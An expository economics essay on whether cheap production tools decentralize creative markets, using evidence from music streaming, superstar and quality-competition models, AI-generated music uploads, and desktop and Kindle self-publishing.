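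Forecasts avoid this problem, and some have failed. Christensen said in 2004 that mobile phones would become modular, with many Chinese manufacturers assembling them from standard chips and software. In 2012, as Stratechery's *What Clayton Christensen Got Wrong* recounts, he worried that Android phones would do to the iPhone what standard PCs had done to Apple's computers. Android did spread to many manufacturers, but the iPhone, which Apple designs as a single system, remained highly profitable.

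### What the view predicts

The view is testable only if its proponents say, before looking at the results, that control will return through distribution. It predicts that one or a few stores will gain most of the sales after a cheap tool brings in many new producers. If buyers continue to use many outlets, the prediction is wrong. A store that was dominant before the tool arrived is poor evidence for the mechanism, since the new works cannot have caused its rise.

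The view also predicts that terms will worsen once sellers depend on the store. These terms include the take rate, the advertising sellers must buy to be noticed, and the refunds they must cover. A take rate that has stayed at 30% since the store opened would not confirm the prediction. Falling fees and stable rules would count against it.

Finally, distributors' share of the industry's profit should rise. If record companies, toolmakers or star creators keep most of the profit, the view is wrong about profit, even where one store handles nearly all sales. But a rising share doesn't prove that a store has imposed worse terms on its sellers. In the game example, the store ended up with all the profit before it changed its fee.

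## The view that audiences and rising quality costs concentrate markets

On this view, an industry can concentrate again without a gatekeeper or a chokepoint, partly because of how audiences choose and partly because of how much producers spend to be chosen. For example, if a thousand game makers got rid of the store and its fee, their sales could still be very unequal because buyers might all choose the same few games.

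### Superstars

Rosen's superstar theory applies when one performance can serve any number of people. Suppose 1,000 people each want to spend $10 on music, and all of them think one singer is slightly better than another. If there are no recordings and each concert hall holds 500, both singers fill a hall, and the better one can charge only a little more. Once recordings exist, the better singer can supply all 1,000 people. Nobody has a reason to pay $10 for the second-best record, so the better singer earns the full $10,000.

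Real audiences are less extreme, since tastes differ and most people want more than one record. But cultural products do fit the theory in an important way, because the best ones usually cost buyers about the same as average ones (Salganik and Watts, *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, 2009).

Cheap recording tools let more singers compete for first place, and a newcomer may win it, but the tools don't make second place pay better. The theory is therefore compatible with Waldfogel's evidence that outsiders have had more hits.

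Adler (2005) argues in *Stardom and Talent* that stars can emerge without the differences in talent that Rosen's explanation starts from. People enjoy sharing music with others who know it, so each new fan has a reason to pick an artist who already has fans. One of several equally good singers can become a star this way. Sales figures can't settle the dispute, because nobody can see how a song would have sold with a different start.

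### The Music Lab experiment

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, got around this problem by running the same market many times. On their website, Music Lab, 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands, rate them and download them for free. Most participants came from a site popular with American teenagers. A college radio DJ and a music editor who were shown the list of bands recognized none of them.

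The website randomly assigned each visitor to one of nine groups. In the independent group, people saw only the names of the bands and songs. In the other eight, called worlds, people also saw how many times earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero. The researchers ran the experiment twice with different participants, with about 700 people in each world. In the first run, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, each world listed its songs from most to least downloaded.

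The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every song has equal downloads and close to 1 when one song has nearly all of them. When people saw download counts but the songs were in random order, the coefficient ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 across the eight worlds. When the list put popular songs first, it ranged from 0.45 to 0.56, compared with 0.19 in that experiment's independent group. In both experiments, every world was more unequal than the independent group.

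The counts also made success harder to predict. A song's share of downloads varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group, even though the worlds had the same songs and similar people. This variation was about 50% larger in the second experiment than in the first, but the increase fell just short of statistical significance. A song's appeal, which Salganik and colleagues measured by its popularity in the independent group, still mattered. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible, so the experiments partly support both Rosen and Adler.

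Sorting the list widened the gap in popularity between songs more than it changed which ones were most popular, since songs had similar average ranks in both experiments. A store can therefore influence inequality somewhat through how it arranges its list, even if it favors nobody. The comparison is imperfect because 36% of participants were female in the first experiment and 74% in the second. But inequality also rose in the first experiment, when the site did not rank the songs, so a store that stopped ranking its products would probably not eliminate the effect while people could still see what others liked.

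Salganik and Watts repeated the sorted version with 2,930 older and more international participants. Inequality in the two new worlds was similar to before, but success was more predictable. The researchers suspect this was because participants listened to about seven songs each, twice as many as the earlier group, which kept good songs from going unnoticed. The winners also changed with the audience. An acoustic ballad called "Life's Mystery" had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight earlier worlds, but it came fifth and sixth in the two new ones.

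The experiment is strong evidence that audiences can create hits by following each other, but weaker evidence about cheap tools, because the number of songs was always 48. Salganik and Watts suggest that people treat popularity as a sign of quality because they can't consider every product. If so, many more new works should make people rely on popularity more, but the experiment did not test this. In the first two experiments, the typical participant listened to only one song. The researchers expected social influence to be stronger in real markets, which also have advertising and critics.

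### Hits and the long tail

In *Should You Invest in the Long Tail?*, Elberse (2008) used sales records to test Anderson's claim that demand would move from hits to obscure products. In three months of 2006, subscribers to the online music service Rhapsody played tracks 32 million times, choosing from a catalog of more than a million. The most popular 1% of tracks received 32% of the plays, and the top 10% received 78%. At Quickflix, an Australian service that rented DVDs by mail, the top 1% of nearly 16,000 titles made up 18% of rentals.

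These figures each cover a single period, so they can't show whether hits were gaining. Elberse and Felix Oberholzer-Gee therefore tracked sales of about 5,500 video titles from 2000 to 2005. The tail grew longer, as the number of titles that sold only a few copies in a given week almost doubled, but the number that sold none quadrupled. Meanwhile, the number of titles that made up the top 10% of weekly sales fell by more than half.

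Quickflix's customer records suggest one reason. Customers who rented at least one title from the most obscure tenth of the catalog rented an average of 50 DVDs in six months, compared with 20 for those who rented from the most popular tenth. More than a third of the first group's rentals came from the most popular tenth, and only 8% from the most obscure. Customers also gave obscure titles lower ratings on average. Elberse concluded that obscure films had no audience of their own but were tried by people who watched a lot of films, while people who watched few kept to the hits.

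Anderson (2008), in *Excellent HBR piece challenging the Long Tail*, welcomed the research but disputed how Elberse had divided hits from the tail. Techdirt's *Selling To The Long Tail Doesn't Mean You Ignore The Hits* explains that many products sell moderately well, so moving the dividing line slightly can greatly change the result. Marginal Revolution's *Has “The Long Tail” been refuted?* (2008) makes a point that Elberse had also made, that 1% of a million tracks is 10,000, about as much music as a typical Wal-Mart stocked. A shop with exactly those 10,000 tracks could have supplied only a third of what Rhapsody's subscribers played.

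This is a good answer to the Rhapsody figures but not to the video figures, which show a change over time and don't depend on how one divides a growing catalog. But Tan and Netessine, using Netflix ratings from almost the same years, found that the ten most popular films lost share. So the evidence is mixed on whether the very biggest hits were gaining share.

Elberse also studied music sales by 3,300 artists between January 2005 and April 2007, when digital sales grew from a third to nearly two-thirds of all units. Artists on independent labels gained some share among obscure titles but lost share among popular ones to major-label stars. That loss conflicts with the gains Waldfogel found for independents on the bestseller lists, although Elberse's data cover little more than two years. The data also reflect a change in how people bought music, not in how cheaply musicians could make it.

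### Why cheaper entry may not bring more firms

Audience behavior can explain why a few works sell so much, but different creators could make those works each year. The economist John Sutton explained in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) why the number of successful firms can also stay small.

In the simplest case, N equal firms make the same product, and each chooses how much to produce. Buyers spend a total of S on the product whatever its price, so a 1% increase in total output lowers the price by about 1%. Each firm makes 1/N of the output, so if one firm produces 1% more, the price falls by about 1/N of 1%. The firm stops expanding when its margin on the extra units just makes up for the lower price on everything else it sells, which happens when its margin is 1/N of the price.

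Each firm thus has sales of S/N and keeps 1/N of them, so its profit before paying the cost of entry is S/N². If entry costs F, new firms keep coming until S/N² = F, which gives:

N = √(S/F)

If buyers spend $100 million a year and entry costs $1 million, the market can support ten firms. If a new tool cuts the entry cost to $10,000, the market can support 100. The number of firms rises only tenfold when the cost falls a hundredfold, because each new firm reduces everyone's margin. Still, cheaper tools bring more firms, as the optimists expect.

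Sutton's result changes when firms can also compete on quality. Suppose a product of quality u costs F₀u^β to develop, where F₀ is the cost of a basic product (u = 1) and β measures how steeply the cost rises with quality. With β = 4.5, a product that is 10% better costs about 54% more to develop. All buyers want the most quality for their money, so a firm that improves its product can charge more and take sales from its rivals.

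If a firm's quality is r times that of its N − 1 rivals, its share of sales is:

1 − (N − 1) / (1 + (N − 1)r)

When r = 1, this is 1/N, as before. The firm's margin also equals its share, so its profit before development costs is S times the share squared. If one of four firms improves by 1%, its share rises from 25% to about 25.56% and its profit rises by about 4.5%. In general, a 1% improvement raises profit by 2(N − 1)²/N percent.

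The same improvement raises development costs by β percent. When firms are free to enter, profit before development costs falls until it equals those costs. A firm then gains from spending more on quality if profit would rise by a larger percentage than cost, and from spending less if it would rise by a smaller one. Both spending and entry settle down only when the two percentages are equal:

2(N − 1)²/N = β

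With β = 4.5, there are four firms, since 2 × 3² / 4 = 4.5. Neither S nor F₀ appears in the equation. If there were five firms, a 1% improvement in quality would raise profit by 6.4%, so they would all keep spending on it until they lost money and one left. If there were three, the same improvement would raise profit by only 2.7%. They would spend less on quality, and the profits they kept would attract a fourth.

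The table shows what happens in a $100 million market when a tool makes development a hundred times cheaper.

| Cost of a basic product | Firms if quality is fixed | Firms if they compete on quality | Each competing firm's development spending | Quality they reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 10 | 4 | $6.25 million | 1.5 |
| $10,000 | 100 | 4 | $6.25 million | 4.2 |

The tool makes the leading products nearly three times as good without making room for another firm. If the market doubled to $200 million, there would still be four firms, and each would spend $12.5 million. (The market must be large enough to support four firms selling basic products. In a smaller one, nobody invests in extra quality and the simpler formula applies.)

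The four firms don't make unusual profits, because each spends everything it earns on development. Concentrated sales therefore need not mean concentrated profit. Buyers can also gain. In *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*, Ford and Stern (2011) simulated a version of Sutton's model in which the number of firms slowly falls once the market is large enough for firms to compete by raising quality. Prices rise as competitors leave, but quality rises faster, so buyers get more for each dollar.

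### Where buyers agree and where they don't

The result depends on two main assumptions. Buyers must agree about which products are better, and firms must be able to improve quality by spending a fixed amount, such as a development budget, that doesn't grow with the number of customers. The example also assumes that a tool cuts the cost of good and basic products by the same percentage, but many tools help beginners more than leading firms. If the tool made a basic product a hundred times cheaper but did not reduce the cost of a product of quality 4, the cost curve would become steeper, with β at about 7.8. There would then be room for between five and six firms, more than four but far fewer than 100.

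*Entry Games and Free Entry Equilibria* (2019) describes a similar model by the economist Richard Schmalensee, in which competition through advertising limits the number of firms only if customers respond strongly enough. A number γ (gamma) measures that response. If γ is 1 or less, a growing market has room for more and more firms. If γ is between 1 and 2, the number of firms can never exceed γ/(γ − 1), which is five when γ is 1.25 and three when it is 1.5. The chapter also mentions media and entertainment as industries where firms can seek the lead by paying for talent and premium content.

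Sutton tested the theory on twenty food and drink markets in six countries, which are very different from music or software. *Product Quality and Market Size* (Berry and Waldfogel, 2003) comes closer to the creative industries by comparing restaurants and daily newspapers across American urban areas. A better meal mostly costs more for each customer, because it takes better ingredients and more work. Larger cities had restaurants of more varied quality, and each kept a small share of the market. A better newspaper needs more reporters, but their salaries don't depend on how many people read the articles. Larger cities had better newspapers, but their markets were not divided among more papers.

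Fixed costs alone do not concentrate a market. A recording costs the same to make however many people hear it, yet Waldfogel (2015), in *Digitization and the Quality of New Media Products*, found that album sales spread across more artists as releases multiplied. Waldfogel suggested that music differs from newspapers and films because listeners' tastes vary more.

Cheap tools can spread sales across more producers where tastes differ, since a jazz fan won't switch to a heavy metal album just because it is better produced. Where buyers agree on what is best, firms are likely to spend the savings on competing to improve quality. Many industries have some of both. Video game players disagree about genres but may agree on which of two racing games looks better, so the top games' large share on the game store Steam could reflect either a quality race or players following each other. Links between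 websites resemble the download counts in Music Lab, while the rising cost of training frontier AI models looks more like a quality race.

These explanations lead to different predictions than the distribution view does. If audiences follow each other, sales should concentrate even where creators can choose among many outlets, and the hits may come from different creators each year. If firms compete by outspending each other on quality, the leaders' development budgets should hold steady or grow as tools get cheaper. If those budgets fell while the number of successful firms grew, that would be evidence against Sutton's explanation.

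## Home recording: did sales move away from the major labels?

In 1979 the Japanese company TEAC started selling the Portastudio, a four-track recorder that used ordinary cassettes. A musician could record several parts one after another and then adjust the volume of each, which had usually required a studio. Bruce Springsteen recorded the 1982 album *Nebraska* on one at home. In the 1990s, programs such as Pro Tools let musicians do this work on computers.

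Home recordings remained hard to sell for longer than they were hard to make. A musician with a finished tape still needed a company to press records and get them into shops. CD Baby began selling independent musicians' CDs online in 1998. Apple opened its iTunes download store in 2003, and distributors such as TuneCore then offered to put anyone's songs in it for a fee. Spotify launched its streaming service in 2008. Streaming brought in 82% of American recorded-music revenue in the first half of 2026, according to the *2026 Mid-Year Music Industry Revenue Report* (2026) from the RIAA, the record companies' trade association.

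A few major labels sold most records before these changes, and three remain: Universal, Sony and Warner. Their share of sales has fallen since 2000. How much it has fallen depends on whether an independent label's record counts as independent when a major distributes it.

### What it cost to launch an artist

The International Federation of the Phonographic Industry, which represents record companies worldwide, estimated in 2010 that launching a new pop act cost about $1 million. The federation had an interest in showing how much labels invest, so the estimate may be high. In the 2015 album study, Waldfogel divides the $1 million into a $200,000 advance to the artist, $200,000 for recording, $300,000 for marketing, and $300,000 for videos and touring. By then, software costing a few hundred dollars could do the work of a studio, but recording was only a fifth of the total.

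The internet reduced some of the other costs. Pop radio stations added only three or four songs a week, and labels spent heavily to get theirs chosen. Online radio, YouTube and review sites gave musicians other ways to find listeners. Among artists with an album in the weekly top 25, the share who also had substantial radio play fell from 60% in 1991 to about 28% by 2010. Independent labels could also survive on smaller sales. Matador Records could make a profit on about 25,000 copies of an album, while a major sometimes needed to sell half a million.

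### Who made the best-selling albums

To find out whether this changed who had hits, Waldfogel listed 203,258 albums released in the United States between 1980 and 2010, using Discogs, a database that music fans compile. He measured success with the Billboard 200, a weekly chart of the best-selling albums.

The chart gives ranks but not sales, so Waldfogel estimated the sales of the album at rank r with a formula:

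weekly sales = α / r^β

The American industry certifies albums that pass 500,000 copies, a million, and so on. Waldfogel estimated β at about 0.6 from the chart histories of 3,272 certified albums, so the top album sells about 16 times as many copies as the hundredth. He then set α for each year so that the sales of all charted albums added up to the industry's total shipments.

| | Start of the decade | End of the decade |
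|---|---|---|
| Different artists on the Billboard 200 in a year | about 600 | about 1,000 |
| Independents' share of those artists | 14% (2001) | 35% (2010) |
| Independents' share of artists in the weekly top 25 | 6% (2001) | 19% (2010) |
| Independents' share of estimated sales | 12% (2000) | 24% (2011) |

Independents gained at every level of the chart, but their share of sales stayed well below their share of artists.

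The Discogs list covered only rock and included about a tenth of all releases, and Waldfogel could not identify the type of label for 51% of the albums on it. This weakens his finding that independents released more albums than the majors from 2001 on. It matters less for the shares in the table, because he took those from Billboard's chart of independent albums.

Waldfogel used one β to estimate sales for the whole period, so his estimates cannot show whether number-one albums began to outsell the rest by a wider margin. The spread of sales he found across more artists comes from artists leaving the chart sooner and making room for others. He also treated sales outside the top 200 as negligible, which leaves out most of the new musicians.

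Piracy makes the cause harder to identify. Industry revenue fell by about a third in the years after the file-sharing service Napster appeared, and the majors cut their releases by more than half. If sales of charted albums also fell by a third, then the rise in the independents' share from 12% to 24% means that their sales grew by about a third while the majors' fell by more than 40%. Most of the change in share would then come from the majors' losses. Cheap recording can help explain the independents' growth, but not the overall decline in sales.

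The research firm Nielsen found that independent labels' share of American sales stayed at roughly 15% throughout the decade. But Nielsen assigned each record to the company that distributed it, so an independent label's album counted as a major's if a major shipped it to shops. For the first half of 2011, Nielsen put the independents' share at just under 13%. The independent labels' association, which counted by who owned the recording, put it at nearly a third.

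The same gap existed in 2024, when independents had 36% of American music consumption by ownership but under 16% by distribution. Both figures are only slightly higher than in 2011, so most of the American shift toward independent labels seems to have happened before streaming took over.

### The majors' share of streaming

Spotify's worldwide figures show a longer decline. Each year, the company reports the combined share of its music streams that came from the three majors and Merlin, which negotiates licenses for many independent labels. The figures through 2022 come from Music Ally's *DIY and non major/Merlin music now accounts for a quarter* (2023), the 2023 figure comes from Music Business Worldwide, and the last two come from Music Business Worldwide's *The Empire Strikes Back*.

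| 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87% | 85% | 82% | 78% | 77% | 75% | 74% | 71% | 72% |

The remaining streams, which grew from 13% to 28%, include most self-released music. But some of the yearly changes reflect contracts more than listening. According to Music Business Worldwide's *The major record companies lost market share again on Spotify last year*, part of the 2024 drop in the combined share of the majors and Merlin occurred because BMG, a large music company, stopped distributing through Warner at the end of 2023. The small rise in 2025 may come from new Merlin members and Universal's purchase of the independent company PIAS.

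Geography probably matters too. MIDiA Research's *Music Market Shares* describes the majors as dominant in North America and Europe but minor players in most other regions. As Spotify gains listeners elsewhere, the majors' worldwide share can fall even if Americans and Europeans don't change what they listen to.

The majors' share of revenue has fallen less. *Smaller independents and artists direct grew fastest in 2020*, an analysis based partly on Spotify's figures, put independents' share of the streaming market at 28.3% in 2018, 29.7% in 2019 and 31.1% in 2020. For all recorded music in 2024, MIDiA Research's *Global Recorded Music Revenues Reach $36.2 Billion in 2024 Amid Slower Growth* (2025) reports that labels other than the majors earned 29.7% of revenue and self-releasing artists earned $2 billion, or 5.5%. That leaves the majors about 65%, almost the same as in 2023. In 2025 self-releasing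 artists lost share, and the other labels gained share only if merchandise, concerts and branding are counted as music revenue.

Independents' share again looks larger when measured by ownership. Spotify's head of music, Hellman, wrote in *From $11B in 2025 Payouts to What We're Building for Artists* that independent artists and labels received half of the royalties the company paid. Only 28% of streams came from outside the majors and Merlin, so roughly a fifth of streams must come from independents who reach Spotify through Merlin or a major's distribution business.

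### Who gets heard

Almost all new recordings now come from outside the majors. Luminate, which supplies Billboard's chart data, counted 106,000 new tracks a day across streaming services in 2025 (*2025 Year-End Music Report*, 2026). The majors and their distribution businesses delivered 3.8% of them. Yet the majors represented all ten of Spotify's most popular songs that year.

Luminate counted 253 million tracks. About 55 million had no plays in 2025, and another 65 million had ten or fewer. About 554,000 tracks had at least a million plays each. Those with between one million and 50 million plays made up 49.4% of all listening. Luminate doesn't give the share for the roughly 12,000 tracks with more plays, but multiplying the number of tracks in each play-count band by the band's minimum gives at least 19%. So about 0.2% of tracks received more than two-thirds of all plays.

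Counting the many unheard uploads makes the hits look more dominant than they are. The number of tracks with at least ten million plays rose by about 11% from 2024 to 2025, close to the 9.6% growth in total listening, so over that one year, at least, hits didn't become scarcer relative to listening. The figures also count songs rather than artists, and a star can have dozens of songs among the most played.

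Streaming services have taken over part of radio's role in choosing what people hear. In a later study, Aguiar and Waldfogel measured how a song's streams changed when Spotify added it to a playlist or removed it. A place on Today's Top Hits, which then had 18.5 million followers, added almost 20 million streams, worth $116,000 to $163,000. The distribution view predicts this kind of control over attention.

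Spotify did not necessarily use its playlists to help the major labels. Aguiar, Waldfogel and a co-author examined the order in which Spotify's editors placed songs on its New Music Friday lists in 2017. If the editors had favored major labels, independent songs should have gone on to do better than major-label songs with the same rank. They did worse, which suggests that the editors gave independents a little help.

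Labels can also pay for attention less openly than by advertising. With Discovery Mode, Spotify's software is more likely to suggest a song if the song's owner accepts a lower royalty on the resulting plays. Pay-for-play has been illegal in radio since the 1950s, but authorities have not effectively applied the ban to streaming, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Music streaming debates 2025 roundup*.

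### Minimum plays before payment

Since 2024, Spotify has paid recording royalties only on tracks with at least 1,000 plays in the previous year. According to Luminate, 88% of tracks had 1,000 plays or fewer on all services combined in 2025, so almost none of them could have qualified on Spotify alone.

But these tracks have very few listeners. Even if each one had the most plays possible in its play-count range, together they would make up less than 1% of all streams. The rule therefore takes payment away from most recordings but moves only a small part of the money. It matters more to self-releasing artists, whose share of industry revenue is about 5.5%.

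Other services have adopted similar "artist-centric" rules, which direct more money to established artists. MIDiA Research blames these rules for a gap that opened in 2025, when self-releasing artists' streams grew faster than their streaming revenue. Their earnings were already low in 2024, when 8.2 million of them earned $2 billion, an average of about $244 each. The number of artists grew more than three and a half times as fast as their revenue, so the average fell by about a tenth.

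### How the majors bought their way back

A major label can also profit from independent musicians by distributing their music. Sony bought The Orchard and AWAL, which deliver independent music to streaming services. The Orchard's share of the American market rose from 3.5% in 2019 to 6.1% in 2022, and in early 2023 it overtook Columbia and RCA to become Sony's largest music unit, according to Music Business Worldwide's *As major label market share falls on Spotify*. In 2025 The Orchard distributed the most popular album on Spotify, by Bad Bunny, who records for an independent label.

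A major label earns less from a song it only distributes than from one under a traditional contract. The label might keep 80% of a recording's income under a traditional contract but only 20% as a distributor, a quarter as much. Market shares by distributor therefore overstate how much of the majors' old income has returned. But a distributor risks less money and can see early which musicians are gaining an audience.

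MIDiA Research found that labels distributed by the majors increased their streaming revenue faster in 2025 than other labels did. The majors' better service may be the reason, but the majors may also have chosen labels that were already growing.

In the largest recent purchase, Universal's Virgin Music Group announced in December 2024 that it would buy Downtown, the owner of CD Baby and other services for independent musicians, for $775 million. The Dutch competition authority, ACM, asked the European Commission to investigate, warning that the deal could raise prices and reduce the supply of music. The Commission opened an in-depth inquiry and sent Universal formal objections.

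On February 13, 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission approves UMG's acquisition of Downtown, subject to conditions* that Universal could buy Downtown if it sold Curve, a system that independent labels use to calculate royalties. Curve holds the accounts of Universal's competitors, and the Commission wanted to protect that sensitive data. According to Music In Africa's *European Commission clears UMG's Downtown deal, orders Curve divestment*, the Commission did not expect the purchase to restrict competition significantly where the two companies' businesses overlapped.

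Complete Music Update's *European Commission approves Universal's $775million Downtown acquisition* reports that IMPALA, which represents European independents and had campaigned against the deal, said the decision "falls short". Independents gained something from the condition, because Merlin and an investment firm are buying Curve, according to Hypebot's *New Report Asks Who Owns the Systems Behind Indie Music?* (2026). But the decision allowed the world's largest record company to acquire one of the first services that let musicians sell without a label.

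### AI-made music

Recording software required someone to play, sing or program the music. Services such as Suno and Udio can now generate a finished song from a written request. Since early 2025, the streaming service Deezer has used detection software to count such tracks among its uploads.

| | Fully AI-made tracks a day | Share of daily uploads |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% |
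| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% |
| October 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% on peak days |

Listening to AI music has grown much less. Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer* put AI tracks at about 0.5% of streams in November 2025. By October 2026 the figure was 1 to 3%, according to Deezer's announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). Deezer judged up to 85% of AI tracks' streams in 2025 to be fraudulent, compared with 8% across its catalog. If that rate still holds, people playing AI music account for only about 0.15 to 0.45% of the service's streams.

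Streaming fraud is profitable because most services pool royalties and divide them by share of streams. Someone who uploads thousands of tracks and has bots play them takes money from every other musician. If AI tracks had 2% of Deezer's streams and Deezer paid for all of those streams, everyone else would lose 2% of their royalties. Refusing to pay for the 85% of those streams that are fraudulent cuts the loss to 0.3%.

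Deezer also labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations. It plans to let users remove them from search results, and to delete tracks that are linked to fraud or that nobody has played for months (Belfiore, 2026, *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés*). The low listening figures are hard to interpret because users would probably hear more AI music if Deezer recommended it. Deezer sells its detection software to other companies, so it benefits from concern about the problem.

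Listeners elsewhere do come across AI songs. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that of the more than 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one AI song in their playlists. In the accompanying survey of streaming users in eight countries, 74% thought they had none. One track is a low threshold, but it shows that AI songs can reach people who aren't looking for them. A few have become minor hits. Luminate mentions a reported $3 million advance for Xania Monet, an AI-generated singer with a song in the top 30 of a Billboard radio chart.

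The large number of uploads has given streaming services a reason to act as gatekeepers. Deezer still accepts AI tracks, but it decides which songs its software may recommend, and this largely determines whether anyone hears them.

### Which layers spread out

Production has spread out, and independents' share of American hits roughly doubled in the 2000s, but the business of supplying music to stores and streaming services remains concentrated. In 2025, Universal distributed 39% of American music consumption, Sony 27% and Warner 19%. Those three shares alone give an HHI of about 2,600, which American regulators would call highly concentrated.

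Streaming is less concentrated than the distribution view suggests. Spotify estimates that it accounts for roughly 30% of recorded-music revenue (Fox Business, *Spotify now represents one-third of the music industry's total recorded revenue*), and Apple, Amazon and YouTube offer most of the same songs. The majors' catalogs also give them the bargaining power that Lyall Taylor described, and Spotify didn't make a full-year profit until 2024, sixteen years after its launch.

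Those catalogs help explain why cheap recording has not reduced the majors' share further. Among the 500,000 most popular tracks in the United States in 2025, songs from before 2021 accounted for 57% of plays. Fleetwood Mac's "Dreams", which came out two years before the Portastudio, was the country's 28th most-streamed song. Independents distributed 20% of the music under 18 months old that Americans consumed, but only 13% of the older music.

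## Desktop publishing and self-publishing: what changes when only production gets cheap?

Musicians had cheap recording equipment for about twenty years before they had an easy way to sell their recordings, and writers and small publishers waited about as long for an easy way to sell their books. By 1985 a desktop computer and a laser printer could do much of a typesetter's work, but most bookshops bought their stock from established publishers and wholesalers, which had little interest in unknown authors. Amazon opened its Kindle store to self-published e-books in late 2007. That 22-year gap gives some idea of what a cheap tool can do while distribution stays mostly closed.

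### Cheap pages, 1985 to 2007

Desktop publishing combined three products. Apple's Macintosh showed a page on the screen roughly as it would look on paper. Apple's LaserWriter printed the page using PostScript, Adobe's language for describing pages. PageMaker, a program that Aldus released in July 1985, let users arrange text and pictures in columns. PageMaker cost $495 and the printer $6,995. With the computer, the whole setup cost about $10,000.

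How much desktop publishing helped depended on how a publication reached its readers. A newsletter publisher could print a few hundred copies and mail them to subscribers, so cheap layout removed one of the main obstacles. A magazine publisher who wanted newsstand space still needed a distributor and usually advertisers.

Small book publishers saved on typesetting but still had to pay for a print run before selling any copies. They then had to persuade wholesalers and shops to stock the book, and shops could usually return unsold copies for a refund. A press that printed 3,000 copies and sold 500 lost money even if layout had cost it nothing.

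Typesetters were losing work before PageMaker. Newspapers replaced metal type with photographic typesetting during the 1970s, and *The New York Times* printed its last edition from metal type in July 1978. With desktop publishing, designers, editors and office staff took over much of the remaining work. It is hard to say how many jobs PageMaker itself eliminated, because the trade was already shrinking and some typesetters became designers.

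Waldfogel writes that even in 2006, an author who hoped for commercial success needed an agent to persuade an editor at a major publisher, and agents turned down most manuscripts. Rejected authors could pay a "vanity press" to print their books, but almost no self-published books were bestsellers when the Kindle appeared.

Bestseller lists are a harsh test of desktop publishing because they leave out the specialist books that small presses were most likely to publish well. They can't show whether large publishers lost some of their total sales to these presses, but they do show that two decades of cheap layout had not produced self-published hits.

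### Who ended up owning the tools

The market for professional layout software concentrated, although the leader changed twice. QuarkXPress, which Quark introduced in 1987, gave designers finer control over type and had overtaken PageMaker at magazines and newspapers by the early 1990s. Adobe bought Aldus in 1994, after American regulators required Aldus to give up FreeHand, a drawing program that competed with Adobe's Illustrator.

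The purchase did not restore PageMaker's lead, so Adobe released a new program, InDesign, in 1999. From 2003 it sold InDesign in a bundle with Photoshop and Illustrator, which many designers already used. InDesign replaced QuarkXPress as the professional standard during the 2000s. In 2013 Adobe began offering new versions of these programs only by subscription.

Adobe could therefore raise designers' costs, but it couldn't control which books reached readers. A publisher could lay out a book in InDesign and send the file to any printer. Most novelists didn't need InDesign, because a novel is mainly plain text, which an ordinary word processor can handle.

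### What the Kindle store changed

Amazon's self-publishing service, now called Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP), removed the remaining steps all at once. An author could upload a manuscript and sell it in several countries without printing it or persuading a shop to stock it. The number of self-published titles then grew enormously, according to Bowker, which issues ISBNs (the numbers that identify books) in the United States. The counts for 2008 and 2012 come from Waldfogel's 2017 article, those for 2018 and 2021 from Publishers Weekly (2023), and the rest from Publishers Weekly (2026).

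| Year | New self-published titles |
|---|---|
| 2008 | about 85,000 |
| 2012 | almost 400,000 |
| 2018 | 1.55 million |
| 2021 | 2.30 million |
| 2023 | 2.64 million |
| 2024 | 2.55 million |
| 2025 | 3.53 million |

Traditional publishers released 642,242 titles in 2025, so self-published works made up about 85% of the total. But these are counts of ISBNs, and a novel published in hardcover, paperback and e-book needs three. The counts also miss many Kindle books, because Amazon doesn't require an ISBN for an e-book. They can even move in the wrong direction, as in 2024, when Bowker's count fell while Reimers and Waldfogel found that e-book releases on Amazon kept rising.

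Americans bought 762.4 million printed books in 2025, only 0.3% more than in 2024, according to figures quoted in a librarian's blog post, RA for All's *Join me in support of WHY I LOVE HORROR* (2026). The number of self-published titles rose 38.7% over the same year. Most of those titles are e-books, so print sales can't show how many people read them.

Bestseller lists provide better evidence that some of the newcomers succeeded. Reimers and Waldfogel found in 2015 that books that were originally self-published had grown from none of the bestsellers in 2007 to over 10% by 2014. In romance, the share was over 40%. In a later chapter on creative workers, Waldfogel identifies the list as *USA Today*'s weekly top 150 and says the shares had already reached those levels in 2012. Self-published authors therefore took five to seven years to reach these shares, after failing to do so in the previous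 22.

These shares count titles rather than money, and a 99-cent e-book can rank above a $27 hardcover. They also include books that a large publisher later took over. For example, Andy Weir sold *The Martian* on Kindle for 99 cents in 2011, and the Random House imprint Crown published it in 2014. As with the musicians who moved to a major label after their first success, a publisher could wait to see which books sold well before taking them on.

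The contrast between the two periods suggests that distribution mattered more than layout, but the Kindle changed several things at once. It eliminated printing costs, made very low prices possible, and gave readers a convenient device. Before 2007, print-on-demand companies could already print one copy at a time and list the book on Amazon, yet self-published books still did not become bestsellers. An online listing was therefore not enough by itself. Cheap e-books and a large group of ready buyers probably mattered as well.

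Traditional publishers' revenue declined gradually. Adjusted for inflation, American book publishers' revenue fell from $38.1 billion in 2002 to $32.6 billion in 2007 and $28.7 billion in 2012, then rose slightly to $29.1 billion in 2017. It fell by 14% in the five years before the Kindle and by 12% in the five years after, so self-publishing can't explain the whole decline. These figures come from a census of firms with employees, which leaves out what most self-published authors earn.

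### Evidence from the merger trial

In 2020 Penguin Random House, the largest American book publisher, agreed to buy Simon & Schuster, another of the five largest. The Justice Department sued to stop the deal, and Judge Florence Pan blocked it in October 2022 after a trial that August. The government's main concern was that authors would be paid less. Publishers compete for promising manuscripts by offering advances, which are payments before publication, and fewer competitors could mean lower offers.

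The court looked at books with advances of at least $250,000. The five largest publishers had 91% of that market, and the merged company would have had 49%. Fifteen years after the Kindle store opened, authors who wanted a large advance still had very few publishers to choose from. These shares exclude self-published authors, who receive no advance, so they don't measure how much of all book sales the five companies kept.

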